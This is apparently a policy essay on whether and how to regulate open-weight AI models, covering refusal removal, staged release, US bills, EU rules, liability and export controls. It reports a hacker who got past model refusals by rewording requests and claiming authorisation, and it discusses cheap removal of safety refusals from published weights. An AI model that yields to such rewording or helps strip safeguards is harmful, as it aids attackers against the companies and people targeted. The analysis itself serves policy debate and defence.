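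Measures of how far open models lag in ability also leave out price. AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was clearly the weakest of the three, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Because open models are only a short time behind closed ones, supporters of openness can argue that releasing an open model adds little to what people can already rent. Supporters of restraint can argue that the same lag gives defenders only a few months to prepare before the ability is available without monitoring, which is how AISI describes the period.

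Which of them is right depends on how much misuse the safeguards on hosted models prevent. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that the work was authorised, and carried on. An open model without refusals would have given this hacker almost no extra help.

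We can't tell from one case how often this happens. Anthropic has also become stricter since then, judging by customers' complaints about Fable 5, and a hosting company can ban an account after a victim reports an attack. The marginal risk of an open model therefore grows as hosted models become better protected, even if the open model doesn't change.

### The case for restraint above a threshold

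The strongest reason for restraint is that developers cannot take back published weights. Withholding a harmless model for six months deprives the public of six months of use, whereas attackers can keep using a dangerous published model for as long as it is useful to them. Developers know least about a capability when it is new, and the model's refusals won't limit the damage while they learn more.

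A capability threshold limits this caution to models that could do exceptional harm. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public over concerns about such harm and has asked governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called more generally for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

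A rule with a capability threshold has to specify how to measure capability. On the same benchmark, Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 a score of 12 per cent and CAISI gave it 61 per cent, mostly because they counted successes differently. A law that banned publication above 50 per cent would have blocked the model under CAISI's method and allowed it under Anthropic's.

Withholding a model's weights also achieves little if a less careful developer publishes an equivalent model soon afterwards. In that case it only delays public access to such a model. The delay may be worth having, but a developer can't know in advance how long it will last.

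Some opponents of open weights make an economic argument. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports, and disputes, the argument by Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, that open models discourage investment in the most advanced ones. Even if Ball is right, his claim concerns the pace of progress and OpenAI's business, and it isn't evidence that any particular release is dangerous.

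### The case for openness

The strongest practical argument for openness is that many people can't do their work with a model that somebody else controls. According to AISI, users of open models can keep their data private, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Hugging Face needed this kind of control when it investigated the break-in to its systems.

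Competition is another benefit of open release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so prices fall towards the cost of computing. An article on the legal site Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build an advanced model from scratch. It argues that these users would turn to Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, which fits both this argument and his company's interest in selling chips.

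The evidence on political constraints supports openness too. Perplexity could revise DeepSeek's R1 because the weights were public. If R1 had been available only through DeepSeek's website, outsiders could not have changed its account of Taiwan. Easy removal makes safety refusals unreliable, but it also limits how far a government or company can control what a model says.

Saxe's argument that capable models may help defenders more than attackers is less certain, though Lambert's observation that nothing visibly changed after GLM-5.3's release gives it some support. TheZvi replies in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that giving both sides the same model is not enough. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws and then persuade everyone to install the repairs, so defenders need a better model or earlier access to the same one.

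American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the exemption on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

The two conditions could conflict. An honest evaluation has to assume that the refusals will disappear, so a very capable model may fail it regardless of how much refusal training it has had. Congress would have to decide whether a failed evaluation excuses the laboratory from the schedule. The proposal works best for models no more capable than the Chinese ones already available, because releasing them adds little risk and would still give American users a supplier outside Beijing's control.

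### Releasing in stages

Staged release is meant to capture the benefits of openness while preserving the chance to learn. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of access that widen as a developer demonstrates a model's safety, rather than a simple choice between open and closed. Z.ai did a brief version of this with GLM-5.3.

Staged release helps most when defenders can use the time. A software company given early access can find a flaw in its product and send out a fix. There is no comparable fix for human vulnerability to a pathogen, although a government could use the time to stock medicines or tighten checks on laboratory orders. Even for cybersecurity, two weeks is very short, since many organisations take months to install updates.

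A staged release only delays publication of the weights unless the developer is prepared to stop before the last stage. Tests of the model's refusals during the early stages can't justify going further, because the refusals won't last once the weights are public. The justification has to come from what the developer learns about the model's capabilities or how well defenders have prepared.

### American rules in December 2026

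No federal law currently requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, and in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing new models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) quotes three unnamed people who said the framework would not cover open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open models made by American companies.

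The difference matters, but outsiders can't settle it from the text because the White House didn't publish the framework. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still secret in September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions.

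The evidence about durability makes it hard to defend exempting open models from review. If a test misses something, a hosted model's developer can add a filter later, but an open model's developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. If officials could test only one group, testing open models before release would give them more findings they could still act on. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, because small open developers may not be able to afford long reviews and their models are still less capable than the best models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* sensibly opposes both a ban on open models and their exemption from duties to reduce risk.

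At the end of September the White House added a second executive order and an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is to carry out the accord with six leading developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up its own standards organisation. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

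States have gone further than the federal government. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Through such laws, the public can learn what a developer knew before a release, but the laws don't make a model's value constraints last longer after it.

In November the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report about Chinese open models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the companies using these models. The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

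A rule based on where a model came from is crude, since it could exclude a Chinese model that an American company has carefully revised. But the evidence on political constraints partly justifies it. Old refusals returned when Perplexity served a compressed copy of R1 1776, and the company's tests had missed them. A buyer can easily weaken an unwanted behaviour without being able to prove that it is gone. Testing the model for its intended task seems enough for an ordinary office chatbot, but a buyer of software that runs a power station might reasonably want to know who trained the original model.

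### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Hashim and colleagues compare them as follows.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release | Other main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
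| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | Full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary could block release | Liability for models' unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would also let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their announcement includes civil penalties and emergency powers but doesn't mention open weights. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for seven more releases from Z.ai at its recent pace.

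The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, and it lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. So a developer that had assessed a hosted model could not simply reuse the result when it published the weights. That is the right approach, because publication removes every safeguard outside the weights and makes those inside them easy to remove.

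Other parts of the July text fit open models badly. It counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a safety incident, but most open licences authorise modification, so removing GLM-5.3's refusals probably would not count. The duty to secure weights against modification applies only to weights that are not public.

The bill's threshold may also exclude the models that matter. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each fragment of text. GLM-5.2, which has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.3, uses about 40 billion parameters at a time. To reach the threshold, Z.ai would have needed roughly

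10²⁶ / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 417 trillion fragments

Developers of recent large models have reported training on tens of trillions of tokens. Post-training adds more compute, but it would have to use far more than pre-training to reach the bill's threshold. The bill would therefore probably not have covered the open model that CAISI called the most cyber-capable to date. Under the July text, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

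The text is more careful about marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook as such a source but not a competitor's model, so a series of small releases can't lower the standard. However, the rule on help with weapons refers only to assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from another open model is publicly available. Congress could remove this ambiguity by using the same wording in both places. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the July text. Representative Lori Trahan has since issued a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, so these details may have changed.

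A 2025 U.S. Senate bill also expressly counted an open release as deployment. Senate negotiators were discussing another proposal in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would apply to the most capable models and override state laws. A law limited to the most capable models would seldom apply to open ones, which trail by several months. It would cover a capability when it first appeared in a hosted model, but usually not when someone later published the weights of a model with the same capability.

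### European rules

Article 53(2) of the European Union's AI Act already excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, though they must still follow the copyright rules. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk" (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers of those models have to assess and reduce that risk whether or not the weights are public.

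The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A model with 40 billion active parameters would reach the EU threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a recent model. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. European law is therefore much more likely than the FRONTIER Act to cover a model like GLM-5.3.

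Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model also can't qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts use by users above a certain size. GLM-5.3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires a security review for very large hosting companies.

Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if, as a rough criterion, the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be 700,000 GPU-hours. Anthropic needed 2,200 GPU-hours to remove refusals from a model more than six times as large. Anyone who only removes refusals will stay far below the threshold, so the rule does not cover the modification that most changes a model's safety.

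The criterion is reasonable for its main purpose of sparing a hospital from a model developer's duties when it adapts a model to its own records. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. The Commission could add a second criterion for people who deliberately remove safeguards and distribute the result. It would need to exempt researchers and specify whether a political constraint counts as a safeguard.

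Amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They banned "nudification" apps from 2 December and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The ban concerns a harmful product, and the postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Neither change determines whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

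### Tests and licences before release

The developer's decision to publish is the last point at which a rule can affect every user of the model. *Responsibility follows control* argues that each rule should apply to whoever controls the decision it covers, just as carmakers, drivers and bars have separate duties to prevent road deaths. The developer controls the training data and the release, other people control later modifications, and hosting companies control access to their services.

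A requirement to test before release can work even if a model's refusals don't last, provided that testers remove the refusals first and find what a skilled attacker could later get the model to do. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows that a company can do this work, but also that the results quickly go out of date, because people later connect the same model to better tools. Testers should therefore report which tools they used and how much effort they spent.

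A licensing requirement also lets the government block a release. That power is justified only if the harm would be severe and the government can judge that harm better than the developer can. *Responsibility follows control* accepts that a government might block publication but says it should do so rarely. That seems right for cybersecurity, where a refusal also deprives defenders of the model. Refusal would be easier to justify for a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, since few people legitimately need that help from a model on their own machine.

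Licensing can also be too permissive. If an official approves a model because it refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, the approval is almost no evidence of how the copies in circulation a week later will behave. It may even mislead companies into thinking a modified version is safe.

### Liability

Under liability rules, a developer or modifier would pay for harm after it happens instead of having to get permission first. This works only if a court can trace the harm to a model and the person responsible can pay.

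The ease of removing refusals strengthens the case for developer liability, because a company can hardly call their loss unforeseeable when earlier models lost theirs within days. But a criminal's deliberate act comes between the release and the harm, and a court may hold the criminal solely responsible. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for *unintended* actions. It may not cover a model whose refusals have been removed and that attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions, because the user intended the attack.

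Strict liability for every misuse would probably end open release of capable models, since a developer can't monitor users or set a price that reflects the risk. A narrower rule could make developers liable if they skipped a required test, hid the result, or published a model above a legal threshold, all of which are within their control.

People who modify models are closer to the harm but harder to sue, because many of them post their work under pseudonyms. Liability would have more effect on a company that advertises an unrestricted model and charges for it, like the start-up in Palo Alto. Such a company has assets and a reputation to lose, and it could check its customers' identities at modest cost. A law would have to distinguish it from a university that removes refusals for research, perhaps based on who receives the model and what they are promised.

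### Duties on hosts

*Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to prevent abuse. Their filters and account bans work even if the model never refuses.

The best open models are too large for most people to run at home. Most people who want to use the full GLM-5.3, for example, have to rent either the model or the processors. A duty to identify customers who use the most capable models for security work would therefore reach many of them. It would not cover people who run an 8-billion-parameter model on a gaming computer, but such a model is also much less dangerous.

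This advantage will shrink as processors get cheaper and smaller models improve. Hosts in other countries may ignore the duty. Identity checks also exclude independent researchers and create records that somebody could steal.

Libraries such as Hugging Face distribute model files without running most of them, so a legal duty on these libraries would mostly mean removing copies. The law would have to define a forbidden model by its behaviour, because uploaders can easily change its name or description.

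### Export controls and foreign developers

Export controls can limit who receives weights that are still private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which controlled the export of some closed models' weights but excluded weights that were already public. The exclusion gave open release a legal advantage, but controlling the export of a file that anyone can download would have been pointless. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

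Export controls can lead a company to switch off a hosted model for all its customers, but no order can do that to a model whose weights are public. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

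Khawam argues that controls on open models can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because they are physical objects and large models need many of them. Limiting chips affects how quickly a foreign developer can train its next model, but it has no effect on weights the developer has already published. It also has little effect on refusal editing, which takes far less computing than training.

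Controls on American open models would have to apply before publication, which in practice means forbidding publication. Another Just Security article points out that requiring developers to check who their users are would destroy open access and do little about misuse within the United States.

Foreign developers are a larger problem for American law. The best open models are Chinese, and an American licensing rule can't stop a company in Beijing from posting model weights on a Chinese server. The government could order American model libraries to delete the weights and forbid American companies to use them, but both measures would mostly affect people who obey the law.

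Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. Listing a company doesn't recall its models or, by itself, forbid anyone to download them. Uren also reports that Beijing was considering its own limits on exporting AI technology, including open weights. A Chinese restriction would reduce the supply of capable open models more than any of the American bills would, because it would apply to the companies that publish the models.

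This limited reach is a good reason not to expect much from national rules alone, but they can still help. American companies also publish weights, and a U.S. rule can keep them from being the first to release a dangerous capability. The European rules apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, though they would be hard to enforce against a company with no European staff or assets.

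### The free-speech objection

An American law that requires permission to publish weights may conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

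Others think the protection goes further. One article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that a language model is itself a model of expressive activity and has a claim to the strongest protection. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a position between these views. It doesn't treat a model's answers as one person's message to another, but it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

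*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove that the film was unprotected. A similar system for weights would need a short deadline for testing and a written standard that a judge could apply, which rules out a secret framework.

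The objection is stronger against laws that require models to refuse certain requests. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that a company's choices about training data, alignment and guardrails are editorial decisions, like those of a newspaper. On this view, the government could not order a developer to train a refusal into a model, just as it could not order an editor to drop a subject.

People can remove refusals from open models, so a law requiring them would restrict speech and still fail to control those models. A rule about whether a model can independently build a working exploit would accomplish more, because it concerns what the model does. It would also be harder for a government to abuse, whereas an official who can require durable refusals about nerve agents might later ask for them about a protest.

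### What a law could require of tamper-resistant safeguards

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* recommends sustained investment in tamper-resistant designs. Funding research is the right policy for now, because no existing method could meet a strong legal requirement for tamper resistance.

A law could not sensibly require safeguards that nobody can remove, because none of the defences in the independent tests met that standard. Requiring a method like SpecDef, which also blocks harmless fine-tuning, would remove much of the reason for publishing weights.

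A fixed minimum cost would be no easier to enforce. If a law required that removing a model's safeguards cost at least $100,000, a regulator could prove a violation by removing them for $5,000, but could never prove compliance, because someone might find a cheaper method the next day. The developer would then be in breach without having changed anything, and could not correct the copies already in circulation. A vaguer duty to use "state-of-the-art" protection would encourage the superficial safeguards that Casper and colleagues warn about.

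Laws could require several useful things today. A developer of a highly capable model could have to:

- test a copy without refusals for dangerous capabilities, and give the results to an independent evaluator before release
- report the lowest cost at which its own staff or outside testers removed the refusals, including by refusal editing
- disclose which subjects it filtered out of the training data, and what it cost to teach them back to the model
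- test the compressed versions that most people will use
- measure how much ordinary fine-tuning weakens the refusals, and warn customers who plan to adapt the model

The last requirement could eventually become a performance standard. Defences against accidental loss have shown some promise in small models, and a user such as a hospital has no reason to attack its own safeguards. Regulators would first need results from models of the size companies use.

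The people deciding on a release should consider how much it costs to remove a model's refusals, but that cost should not by itself entitle a developer to publish. If two models are equally dangerous without their refusals, a removal cost of $40,000 instead of $4,000 is a weak reason to approve one and reject the other, because either sum is small for a criminal group, and one person who pays it can share the modified model with others. A developer that wants a much higher cost to count in its favor should have to show that outside experts, free to choose their methods, tried and failed to remove the refusals for less on the model it intends to publish.
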